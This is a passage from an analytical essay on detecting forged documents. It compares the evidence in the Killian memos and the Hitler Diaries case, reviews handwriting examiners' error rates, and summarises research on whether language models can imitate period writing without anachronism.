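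The method also cannot distinguish between typefaces that share the same set of widths. Phinney (2020), in *Detecting Backdated Documents Through Line Layout Approaches to Font Identification*, acknowledges that tests have covered only a handful of fonts at a time and that nobody has measured the method's reliability on a larger scale. The lack of a known error rate matters less for the memos, where the choice was between Times and the fonts of the few proportional machines on sale in 1972, than it would if an examiner had to pick one font out of thousands.

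Phinney accepts that a large typesetting machine of the period could have produced the memos, so their spacing is an anachronism only for office equipment. Similarly, the polyester in the 1941 diary existed that year, but only in a British laboratory. Phinney argues that nobody would have taken a private memo to a printer just to put it in a file. That seems right to me, though it rests on common sense about how people behave rather than on evidence from the type.

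Phinney has also offered $1,000 to anyone who can find a counterexample. *Rather still deluding himself on Bush memos* states that the device must reproduce the memos' line endings, must have been available around 1973, and must not be a full-scale typesetting machine. After eight years nobody had proposed one. The unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than the simulation, because few people may have looked for such a device. But Phinney repeated the offer to audiences of typographers, and the memos' defenders had a strong reason to search.

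### The Word overlay and the fit of the letters

The best-known demonstration came from Charles Johnson of the blog Little Green Footballs. On 9 September he typed out the memo of 18 August 1973 in Microsoft Word, using Times New Roman and the default tab stops. Boing Boing's *Did the White House release forged documents about Bush's service record?* (2004) quotes his report that the spacing was "identical in every respect". Johnson also made an animation that switches between the two versions. Willison (2004) repeated the test in Word on a Mac the same day, and the spacing again lined up.

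Joseph Newcomer, a programmer who had worked on electronic typesetting in the early 1970s, made his own replicas. In the Washington Post article *Expert Cited by CBS Says He Didn't Authenticate Papers*, he said he was "100 percent sure" that the memos were fake.

Crooked Timber's *Getting Technical about the Killian Memos* (2004) objected that this was a textbook fallacy. Even if memos produced in Word would look like Word documents, the resemblance does not prove that Word produced these. This is correct as deductive logic, but the match can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely a 1973 typewriter was to produce the same result. Johnson's experiment could not answer that because he had no typewritten version to compare. Phinney's simulated Composer font provides that comparison.

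Mahablog objected that Word's designers imitated typewriters, down to the half-inch tab stops that typing teachers recommended, so anyone with the right font can reproduce a typed page in Word. This is a good reason not to treat the matching tabs as evidence of forgery, but it is less persuasive about the lines of text, because the right font would need the typewriter's own letter widths, and the font that fitted the memos was Times.

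The number of people who vouched for the overlay also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In AlterNet's *blog gate* (2005), a reprint of a Columbia Journalism Review article, Corey Pein complains that Newcomer copied Johnson's experiment, that Johnson's blog then cited Newcomer as authoritative confirmation, and that the Washington Post quoted Newcomer two days later. No Oil for Pacifists' *Newcomer Speaks; Dan Denies* (2005) reports Newcomer's reply that he was still certain, which does not answer the complaint. Repeating Johnson's experiment shows that he did it properly but does not add a second kind of evidence.

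Newcomer also pointed to how the letters fit together. In a pair such as "fr", a digital font lets the top of the "f" hang over the "r", and he argued that no office machine of 1972 could do this. The effect resembles kerning, in which software adjusts the space between particular pairs of letters. A Power Line reader had claimed that the memos were kerned and that word processors do this automatically. But Word left kerning off by default until recently, as Phinney says in an interview with Shaidullina (2025), in *Just because someone is suspicious doesn’t mean there’s anything to look into*. Real kerning would therefore have been evidence against the memos having been typed in Word with its default settings.

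Newcomer's version avoids that mistake, because the overhang is part of the letter's design. But an overhang of half a point is less than one dot in the files CBS posted, and letters that have spread in copying may touch even without one, so the overhang is much weaker evidence than the line endings.

### The case for a typewriter

Bill Glennon, a technology consultant who had repaired typewriters in New York from 1973 to 1985, thought the critics did not know the machines. He said that IBM had models that could produce the spacing and that customers often ordered special keys, so a raised "th" was not unusual. Daily Kos, a left-wing blog, added that IBM had developed typefaces like Times for its office machines. These points make a respectable case that a typewriter could have produced the memos, since the armed forces owned some typewriters with proportional spacing, IBM's Press Roman looks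 like Times, and the copies were poor enough to hide small differences.

A special key could account for the "th" and the "#", but it would not change the width of every other letter. Phinney similarly replies to the point about typefaces that IBM's designs resembled Times in style, but none had its widths. He also noticed that the memos' "th" rises above the tops of the capitals, so on any of the suggested machines the typist would have had to shift the paper, type two letters and shift it back. The same typist left stray spaces elsewhere, as in "147 th". Phinney suspects somebody added them to stop Word from raising the letters automatically, but he calls this circumstantial.

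David Hailey, who taught technical communication at Utah State University, made the most detailed case that the memos were produced on a typewriter. His first study, *The following evidence from a forensic examination of the Bush memos* (2004), relied on the faxed versions. Mary Mapes, the CBS producer responsible for the broadcast, was impressed enough to send it out in support of the story, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. She and a colleague later let Hailey scan photocopies that had not been faxed. Phinney asked her for the same access and got no answer.

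In *Finding the Fingerprints in the Bush Memo Fonts*, Hailey used these better copies to identify what looked like worn type. Nearly every "e" was faulty at the top left of its bowl and at the right end of its crossbar. In the memo of 1 August 1972, 27 of 39 "t"s were missing most or all of the left half of the crossbar, while the "t"s of 4 May were less damaged, as if the type had worn down over the summer. The faults always appeared in the same place but never looked exactly alike. Hailey argued that real damage varies in this way, whereas a digital font made to look worn repeats an identical flaw.

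Phinney attributes the irregular letters to copying and scanning, which explains why no two faults look alike. It may also explain why the faults recur in the same place, since copying tends to lose the thinnest strokes first. It does not obviously explain why the "f" kept its crossbar in the August memo when the "t" did not. Hailey's count would be more informative if compared with the same count for a computer printout copied as many times.

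Hailey also found evidence in the layout. The heading of the August memo was off centre, some gaps between lines were not a whole number of line spaces, and the left edge of the text drifted although the lines themselves stayed level. The drift may have come from paper slipping sideways as it went through a machine, since a page placed crooked in the copier would have tilted lines as well.

His own overlay in Word matched the text only after he added 0.025 points between letters, and even then not everywhere. He took this as evidence that the memos were not written in Word. But a typical letter in 12-point Times is about 5 points wide, so the correction is around half a percent. A copier that enlarged the page by that much would have had nearly the same effect.

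Hailey's argument about the typeface was stronger. In Times New Roman, the middle stroke of the "F" is a fifth shorter than that of the "E", but in the memos the two are the same length. Phinney agrees that this rules out Times New Roman. He thinks the typeface is Times Roman, which is nearly identical and has the same letter widths, and that the forger probably used a Mac. If he is right, Tytell and the bloggers named the wrong font, but their conclusion about the date still holds because no office machine of 1972 had either typeface.

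Hailey thought the typeface was probably Press Roman or something derived from it, but wrote that he could not say whether the memos were genuine. Worn type would show that somebody used a typewriter, but not when. Phinney thinks the forger may have typed the memos on a later machine and backdated them, and reports that Hailey conceded in private correspondence that this was likely. By Phinney's account, the two men no longer disagree about whether the memos are forgeries, only about how they were made.

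### Fonts with a release date

Digital fonts can make a document easier to date because they have release dates. Phinney told Shaidullina about a rabbinical school certificate dated 1968 with the holder's name in Monotype Corsiva, a font from 1995.

A font's release date can be misleading because people may have used the font earlier. In 2017, the examiner Robert Radley found Calibri in a declaration dated February 2006 from Maryam Nawaz Sharif, the daughter of Pakistan's prime minister, although the font did not go on sale until January 2007 (WPSU, 2017). According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Radley later acknowledged that tens of thousands of people had used test versions before the launch. Dawn's *IHC says trial court order against Sharif family was ‘incorrect’* (2022) reports that the Islamabad High Court noted the font's limited earlier availability when it rejected the case against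 her.

Phinney expects AI to make this kind of dating harder. If AI generates unlimited fonts, it may be impossible to find out when a particular one came into use. This is less of a problem for documents supposedly typed in 1972, because a new design would not match any typeface available then. A faithful digital copy of an old typeface is a bigger problem. Phinney's simulated font already has the Composer's exact widths, so line endings that fit a Composer do not prove that anyone used one.

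## Factual errors and handwriting comparison in both cases

Former Guard officers checked the facts in the Killian memos against records and memories of the time, much as the West German archivists had done with the Diaries. The errors the officers found were much weaker evidence of forgery than those in the Diaries. Handwriting comparison misled Stern in 1982 and gave CBS less support than it claimed in 2004.

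### How the archivists checked the Diaries

Henke and Oldenhage could not start reading until the weekend of 30 April 1983, because callers spent the week asking the Federal Archives whether the Diaries were genuine. Henke then worked on the historical background, while Oldenhage separately worked on the details of the subjects the Diaries mentioned.

The Diaries were surprisingly dull. Hitler disliked writing, yet the diarist had never corrected a word. The diarist usually mentioned laws on the day they were published, without describing the political process behind them or adding anything to what newspapers had printed at the time. The entries on the beginning of the Second World War contained well-known speeches and directives but did not mention the annihilation of the Jews. Henke treated this as grounds for suspicion, not as proof. That was sensible, because the argument depends on a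 view of what Hitler would have written, and a defender of the Diaries could reply that he kept a dull diary.

The two archivists therefore looked for factual errors. Besides the law that nobody ever issued, they found one in the entry for 9 January 1934, where the diarist describes urging President Hindenburg not to spare Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman whom the Nazis blamed for the Reichstag fire. Reich Chancellery records showed that Hindenburg had already rejected the Dutch request for mercy on 6 January, so he would have known of the decision during the supposed conversation even if Hitler did not.

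Gürtner's premature title is better evidence of a later date, although the argument has a small gap because Henke dates only the *official* use of the title. If Gürtner's takeover of the Prussian ministry was already planned in June, somebody might have used the title informally.

Heidemann had heard a similar objection in 1981. According to Harris, Heidemann read Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general, some entries about Hitler's visits to Mohnke's old regiment. Mohnke told him that the troops had not yet occupied one of the barracks and that the regiment received the name used in the entries much later. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had written down what he was planning to do. That could explain an entry about a visit that never took place, but hardly the use of a name the regiment did not yet have.

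### Errors copied from a later book

Some officials at the Interior Ministry still thought the historical findings insufficient, so the Archives asked Stern for more volumes. A courier brought four from a Swiss bank, and within hours the archivists had identified the forger's main sources. These were the Nazi party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, and Max Domarus's post-war edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, which also lists Hitler's daily or weekly engagements from 1932. The forger had often quoted both directly and repeated many of their mistakes.

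A factual error alone doesn't show when a diary was written, since Hitler could have misremembered an event in 1935 and a forger could have got it wrong in 1982. But suppose that Domarus, while compiling his edition, accidentally moved a reception from Tuesday to Wednesday, and a diary entry also puts it on Wednesday. This could be a coincidence once, but not repeatedly. Domarus could not have copied the mistakes from diaries that nobody had seen, so the diarist must have used his book, or something derived from it, and therefore written after the war. The copied mistakes are anachronisms, like the thread in the binding, because they did not exist until Domarus made them. Correct facts can't show such copying, since two writers can learn them independently.

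The argument works only for mistakes that began with Domarus. He relied heavily on the *Völkischer Beobachter* and other newspapers, and any mistake he took from them was already in print in the 1930s. It would have been odd but not impossible for Hitler to look up his own activities in the party newspaper. Henke gives no example of a copied mistake and does not separate Domarus's own mistakes from those he took from newspapers, so readers cannot judge how many were conclusive.

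He reports a "striking coincidence" between the events that Domarus included and those in the Diaries. This is some evidence that the diarist drew on Domarus, because someone working only from a newspaper would have had many more events to choose from and would probably have chosen differently. Both works also omit secret meetings that historians later discovered in archives. A document generated by a language model could reveal its origin in the same way, since the model's training data on 1934 also comes partly from later books.

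The mistake that Henke found most striking concerns a telegram that Hitler sent to Ritter von Epp in August 1937, congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. Domarus quotes the telegram correctly, but in the Diaries von Epp congratulates Hitler. Hitler was 48 at the time, so he would have had to enlist two years before he was born. No lapse of memory explains this, but a forger copying in a hurry could easily confuse the sender with the recipient. The error is therefore very strong evidence that Hitler did not write the entry, but it does not show when the forger wrote it, because he could have made the same slip copying from a newspaper in 1937.

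Kujau worked in a hurry and later said he had written one volume in three hours. The size of the collection had impressed Trevor-Roper, who asked himself who would forge sixty volumes when six would have been enough. But writing sixty volumes also gives a forger ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Henke thought that any historian who knew recent German history could have exposed the Diaries, and that Stern's own historians would have done so if the reporters and managers had not excluded them.

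### Errors in the Killian memos

Nobody has traced the errors alleged in the Killian memos to a later book, so their weight depends on how likely a real officer was to make them. The most damaging one is in the memo of 18 August 1973, where the writer complains that Colonel Walter "Buck" Staudt is pushing to "sugar coat" Bush's evaluation. Slover revealed in *Memo's date spurs questions* (The Dallas Morning News) that Staudt had left the Guard on 1 March 1972, almost a year and a half earlier.

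A CBS staff member told Slover that Staudt had remained very active after retiring and was a bully. The staffer also thought the memo acknowledged his retirement by adding that "Austin is not happy either". Staudt's last post had been at the state headquarters in Austin, so a writer who believed he was still there would not have listed Staudt and Austin separately. A former Guard official instead took the same words to mean that the writer thought Staudt was still commanding the group in Houston, as he had before moving to Austin. The memo mentions a message "from group" just before it names Staudt, which makes the official's reading a little more natural. Earl Lively, who had directed Air Guard operations at the state headquarters, added that a retired colonel could not affect anybody's promotion.

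This is a serious objection, since someone working from Guard records from a few years earlier could easily have made the mistake. But it is not an anachronism, because Staudt was alive in 1973 and could have telephoned his former colleagues. CBS also made the discrepancy look worse than it was by describing him on air as "the man in charge" of the Texas Air National Guard, which the quoted lines of the memo do not say.

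The memo of 4 May 1972 orders Bush to take a flight physical "not later than" 14 May. William Campenni, a former Texas Guard pilot, pointed out that the base was closed on 13 and 14 May for Mother's Day weekend. This is weak evidence of forgery, because 14 May was a deadline and Bush could have gone earlier. Even if the writer expected him that weekend, a real commander might have forgotten the holiday.

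The deadline is also odd because, according to Killian's former secretary, Knox, pilots had to take the physical before their birthday, and Bush's is on 6 July. A commander would not normally have needed to insist on a date more than seven weeks earlier, but he might have done so if he knew the pilot was about to leave. Bush left for Alabama in mid-May.

Knox also said that the memos contained Army terms the Air Guard never used. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Dan Rather’s Deceptive Reporting on George W. Bush*, by a former member of the Texas Air Guard, criticizes the use of "OETR", an abbreviation for Bush's evaluation, and of outdated serial numbers. The Army terms were in use elsewhere in 1972, so they are evidence more of who wrote the memos than of when. An officer who had worked with the Army might have picked them up. Knox had spent more than two decades at the base, so her view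 of its vocabulary deserves some weight, although she was recalling it thirty years later. The best check would be to look for the same terms in Killian's undisputed memos, but the military had released only about half a dozen.

Another objection was that nobody could find any record of the flight inquiry board requested in the memo of 1 August 1972. Regulations required such a board after a pilot was grounded, so the request itself is plausible. The Guard may have ignored the request or lost the paperwork.

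The Staudt reference and the Army terms are therefore the best of these arguments, but they are less persuasive than the line endings. Journalists had good reason to concentrate on the type, although the Daily Signal's contributor complains that they neglected the contents.

### Knox's account

Knox was 86 when she flew to New York to speak to the CBS presenter Dan Rather. In CBS News' *For The Record* (2004), she said she did not type the memos but had typed others with the same information. By her account, Killian kept a "cover-your-back" file about Bush's missed physical and pressure from above. She suggested that somebody had seen the real memos and tried to reproduce them. When Rather read her the line about Staudt, she replied that this was "absolutely the way he felt".

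FAIR (2004), a media watchdog, noted that Knox's testimony rebutted several of the reasons news organisations gave for doubting the memos. Killian's family, for example, had said it was not in his nature to keep detailed personal notes, but Knox remembered a whole file of them. She also supported the story about Staudt, although Rather had put the quotation to her first and she was recalling another person's feelings from three decades earlier.

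CBS presented her belief in the contents as support for its broadcast. Her belief may support what the broadcast said about Bush's service, but it does not make the memos more likely to be authentic. Someone reconstructing real memos would also have produced accurate contents. A forger who had never seen Killian's files could also have got the central fact right, because public records showed that the Guard had suspended Bush from flying for missing his physical.

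### Why handwriting experts accepted Kujau's work

In 1982 the archivists could not check the contents of Stern's documents, because they had only scattered sheets with no indication of which office they came from. Henke therefore advised Stern to consult handwriting and scientific experts.

Heidemann and his colleague Thomas Walde gave Max Frei-Sulzer, a former head of the Zurich police's forensic department, a single page from a diary. For comparison, they supplied a handwritten draft of a telegram from Heidemann's collection, but Kujau had forged that too. Walde soon added more of Kujau's forgeries. He then engaged Ordway Hilton, an American examiner who could not read German. Hilton reported that there was "just no question" that one person had written both documents he had received.

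Hilton was correct that the two samples had the same writer, because Kujau had written both. Handwriting comparison can show that two samples have the same writer, but an examiner relies on the provenance of the exemplar to know who that writer is. Hilton, like Stern, assumed it was Hitler.

The contaminated exemplars do not explain the opinion of the German police, although popular accounts often treat all the handwriting reports together. According to Henke, the Rhineland-Palatinate examiners received three originals and one copy from Stern, along with genuine Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives, and still concluded that the papers seemed to be in Hitler's handwriting. The quality of the forgery must be part of the reason, since Henke called the imitation a seeming "masterpiece". There was also little to compare it with; the archivists who studied the Diaries in 1983 concluded that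 Hitler had written too little by hand for a proper comparison.

The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* (1983) reports that Hans Booms, the head of the Federal Archives, said his office had pronounced eight documents from Stern genuine, though only one of them appeared to be from the Diaries. Booms's figure differs from Henke's four, and Henke attributes the finding to the police. But on either account, nobody had compared a whole volume with Hitler's handwriting before Stern bought the collection.

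### Matley's opinion of the Killian signature

CBS said the examiner Marcel Matley had found Killian's signature authentic. Only the memo of 4 May 1972 had a full signature, so even a sound opinion about that signature would have left the other three memos largely unsupported. On 14 September 2004 Matley told The Washington Post that there was "no way" he could authenticate the documents, because they were copies far removed from the originals. Both statements can be true, because a genuine signature on a copy may have come from another page, but CBS had treated an opinion about the signature as an opinion about the whole document. Another examiner, Eugene Hussey, gave the "limited opinion" that Killian had neither signed nor initialled the memos.

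Matley belonged to an association of examiners that accepts training in graphology, the attempt to read personality from handwriting. Tytell was affiliated with a rival board that rejects it. *Background on Document Authentication* recommends hiring four or five examiners from different schools, having each work without knowing about the others, and not calling a document authentic unless they agree. This is good advice, but it would not have helped Stern, because examiners who all receive the same forged exemplars can agree and still be wrong about who wrote them.

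### How often examiners are wrong

Critics had argued since at least 1989 that no body of research showed how accurate handwriting identification was. The largest test so far is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022). In it, 86 practising examiners compared scanned samples, most of them about half a page long, and chose one of five answers ranging from "written" by the same person to "not written". The researchers deliberately paired samples from people with similar handwriting.

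| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Examiners were about 17 times (54.0 ÷ 3.1) as likely to reach a definite "written" when the writer was the same as when the writer was different, and about 7 times as likely to reach "probably written". These likelihood ratios are useful evidence but far from "no question". Confidence was also a poor guide, since the examiners rated most of the comparisons that led to a false "written" as easy or very easy.

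Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3.1% rate understated the risk to innocent people. It leaves out wrong answers of "probably written" and includes inconclusive cases in the denominator. Kukucka counted those answers as errors, dropped the inconclusive cases and arrived at 8.2%. *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) defended the distinction between definite and qualified opinions, but noted that Kukucka's calculation should give 9.3%.

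Both figures are legitimate, and which one to choose depends on how people use the opinions. The West German police had said only that the papers "seemed" to be Hitler's, which would not count as an error under the stricter definition. But that opinion helped reassure Stern, so Kukucka's figure is closer to a client's risk.

Neither figure measures how well examiners detect forgery, because the samples were natural handwriting without signatures and no writer was imitating another. The closest test was ten comparisons of twins' handwriting, in which examiners gave false "written" answers 8.7% of the time, against 2.5% for other pairs of different writers. A practised forger who has studied the exemplars might match the handwriting more closely than a twin who isn't trying to copy it.

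*How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, a 2024 study in the Journal of Forensic Sciences, is more relevant to signatures. Forty-five examiners from nine countries judged whether signatures were genuine, disguised or simulated. They did better than chance, but their performance varied with the complexity of the signature. Each examiner made only nine comparisons, too few to give an error rate for a case like Killian's, in which the examiner had one full signature and no original.

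## Tests of whether language models can write like the past

A typed or generated text has no handwriting to compare, so an examiner has to look for anachronisms in its wording and facts. Henke found both kinds of error in the Diaries. Researchers have since tested whether language models make similar errors, because historians and social scientists hope to use models to simulate how people once wrote and thought, and anachronisms would make the results unreliable. The tests were not designed with forgery in mind.

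### How modern wording gets into period text

A language model learns from its training text which words tend to follow which, and most of that text usually comes from recent decades, so its word choices still reflect modern usage when a user asks for prose from 1888. In an example from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a medical textbook of 1888 calls the ventricular stroke "the real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "the primary driver". The model's words all existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960, so the phrase is suspicious but not impossible, like Perlon thread in 1941.

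Modern knowledge and attitudes can also appear in a model's imitation of old writing. Reference books from before the First World War often blamed the disease beriberi on a fungus, and a writer in 1913 imagined sunrise on the moon as richly coloured because nobody had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. To imitate these writers, a model has to leave out what nearly all its training text says on the subject. A similar bias affects how models read old documents. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), models from six families tended to overestimate the warmth described in historical records from Central Europe, although this trend explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in their errors.

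Researchers have tried three remedies. The cheapest is prompting, in which the user gives a finished model instructions and samples of period prose. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on period text. The most expensive is training a new model entirely on old text.

### The 2025 comparison

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compared all three. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style, with either one or twenty examples. They also tested GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Because people are poor at dating short passages, they trained another language model to estimate when a text was published.

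This automated judge placed most of the genuine passages and most of GPT-1914's in the early twentieth century, but its estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from genuine prose, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.006 for GPT-1914, 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so extra examples did not help. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages worked much better, giving a divergence of 0.002.

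But a judge that only estimates dates may miss a modern idea in old-fashioned prose. The researchers therefore chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, wrote a question for each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on the questions and answers. Three experts then marked whether the models' answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. Some of the prompted answers were anachronistic because they said that something was not yet known in 1914.

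The 80% figure is hard to interpret because these experts never judged genuine passages in the same way. They found the task difficult, often had to do research, and agreed with each other only 79% of the time. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports a test that mixed genuine Victorian excerpts with text from a model. The two humanities scholars who read them each mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine writing. Even if such a reader caught every fake, a verdict of "machine-made" would be only about 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) as likely for a fake as for a genuine passage.

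Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens therefore added a second test, in which new experts had to pick the genuine answer to a question from four unlabelled ones.

| Source of the answer | Times chosen as genuine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

The experts picked the genuine passage 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so on average they could clearly tell the difference. When they were wrong, they had usually chosen the fine-tuned model's passage. The 44% error rate is still a concern for an archive, since a forger may need only one document to pass. The experts also had an easier task than an examiner, who has no genuine version of the same letter to compare with the disputed one and doesn't know in advance how many of the documents are genuine.

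### How Chronologic scores an answer

In September 2026, the same three researchers and four others released Chronologic, a set of 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The texts include diaries, letters, trial records and textbooks. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a theosophical periodical of 1903. Some ask for facts or a missing phrase, while the hardest ask the model to write a passage or line of dialogue that could have appeared in that context.

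Two specially trained models score the style. One estimates the date of an answer, and the other estimates whether it is authentic period writing or a language model's imitation. The researchers compare both estimates with those for genuine passages of similar date and length, because the scoring models make mistakes on genuine text too.

Anthropic's Claude models judge the content. For 520 fairly simple questions, an answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good as the genuine one. The other 346, which include all the writing tasks, allow partial credit. Here the judge compares the answer with several references, some genuine and some decoys, and the researchers convert the wins and losses into a strength, θ, much as chess players receive ratings. Under this method, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

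P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θB − θA))

One question was how an American army engineer in 1861 would have defended large smooth-bore guns against the newer rifled ones. The two genuine passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and a decoy written by Claude Opus 5 has 1.34. By the formula, the decoy has a 49% chance of beating the weaker genuine passage but only a 5% chance against the stronger one. GPT-4o's answer, at −1.65, has about a 5% chance against even the weaker passage. It probably scored lower because it referred to a time when "rifled technology matures further", which suggests too much knowledge of the future. The decoy may be ranked too high because another Claude model was the judge, which is why the researchers left Claude out of the main comparison.

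### Which models led

The final scores run from 0 to 100. For writing tasks, the researchers set the average genuine passage at 90.

| Model | Writing passages | Knowledge | Fit with target date | Average dating error | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 years | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 years | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 years | 88.4 |
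| Talkie-1930, chat version | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 years | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 years | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 years | 23.7 |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equal at writing. The finding that prompting fails is therefore out of date for period style. GPT-4o's answers read on average as 79 years too modern, and GPT-6 Astra's as only four. The judge can't date a single letter that precisely. It is typically off by about 17 years on a single genuine passage, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The score for fit with the target date is more informative because it reflects the whole spread of errors, and GPT-6 Astra's is almost perfect.

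These models still differ from period writers mostly in their exaggeration. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and their women are too pious. Such exaggeration is a sign of imitation but not an anachronism, because the words are old enough and only overused. An examiner who checked only when each word came into use would miss it.

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 avoided sounding like a model far more often than the others, although fine-tuning made it worse at facts and at filling gaps. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, since fine-tuning raises it so easily. The same caution applies to using such a judge on disputed documents. The judge classified 88% of a test set correctly. If it is equally accurate on genuine and generated text, it is about 7 times as likely to label a genuine text "authentic" as a generated one (0.88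 ÷ 0.12). For text from the fine-tuned model, this likelihood ratio must be much closer to 1.

### Why writing proved harder than judging

To compare the two skills, the researchers took answers that had earned less than half credit and showed each one, next to the genuine answer, to the model that had written it. They asked the model to choose between the two. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the genuine text 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

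A likely explanation is that a writer must get every phrase right, while a judge needs to notice only one mistake. The researchers suggest two other explanations: historical imitation may be an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to do, or reasoning models may have become better at criticism than earlier models.

The test made judging easier than it would be in practice, because the model had a genuine answer to compare with its own, which a forger inventing a letter would not have. The researchers did not test whether a model that recognises a weak answer can then improve it, though they think it likely. Writing scores have risen quickly, from 26 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 72 for GPT-5.6 in 2026.

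### Models trained only on old text

Underwood and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training only on period text was the one method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Later projects have found that this is true only if every book in the collection is dated correctly.

The most thorough attempt is TypewriterLM, a model that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained on text from 1700 to 1913 and describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. The corpus contains about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), nearly 98% of them from books digitised by Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. They also taught the model to answer questions. Developers normally do this with examples written by people or other models today, but to keep modern language out, the researchers allowed the sample answers to contain only words from a particular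 period source, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

They tested the cutoff with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. The first test measured how unexpected the model found a description of each event:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length in bytes

The average rose from about 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for those after it. For a 60-byte description, this difference makes the text more than four million times less probable. A modern model showed no such rise at 1913. This is good evidence that the cutoff had an effect, but individual leaks may not show up in an average.

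In the second test, the researchers asked the model what each of 1,744 events was and when it happened. The descriptions contained no year, and a modern model could identify all the events. One version of TypewriterLM gave the correct year and some further correct detail for 6.2% of the events before 1914, but for only one of the 1,168 later events (0.1%). Under a looser standard that did not require the year, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

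The model showed a few leaks of later knowledge. It dated the republic of Czechoslovakia to 1918 and the International Labour Organization to 1919, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced two of these leaks to series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library catalogue gave only each series' first year, so a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that mentioned Martin Luther King was treated as a publication of 1789. The true amount of later knowledge may be greater than 0.1%, because the model recalls so few events from its own period that it would probably also fail to recall many later ones in its training data.

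Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found similar leaks in Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on pre-1931 text. An early version could name Franklin Roosevelt's legislation, and the main version has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The model also picked up modern habits when the researchers trained it to converse, because they used Claude to rate its replies. After this training, the early version wrote in lists, like a modern website.

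Researchers are extending the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff.

Even a model with no leaks would be of limited use to a forger. A cutoff excludes later events but doesn't prevent the model from mixing up the order of earlier ones. A model trained on text up to 1946 could still give Gürtner his title too soon, as the Diaries did, because the title would appear many times in its training text. Talkie-1930 has a related weakness in style, as its answers read about 13 years too modern on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades. It would also be unsuitable for forging a memo dated 1972, because its training text stops at the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues chose that cutoff because later works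 are still under copyright in the United States.

### Imitating one person's style

The Diaries and the Killian memos were each presented as the work of a particular author, so sounding like their period would not have been enough. People have long tried to imitate an individual's writing without language models. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

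Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a particular person's writing well enough to evade authorship verification. They gave it samples of the person's emails, text messages or social media posts and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that style. They then used six established methods to compare each rewritten text with the person's known writing and calculate a likelihood ratio. Most of the ratios favoured a different author, and more elaborate instructions made no consistent difference.

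Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the writing of the people it was imitating, who repeated themselves more. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected text by other people, which suggests that they were partly detecting machine writing. For a letter dated 1972, evidence of machine writing would be as damaging as a finding that someone else wrote it. The methods' confidence was lowest for the emails, which came from employees of the energy company Enron and are the closest of the three types of text to an office memo.

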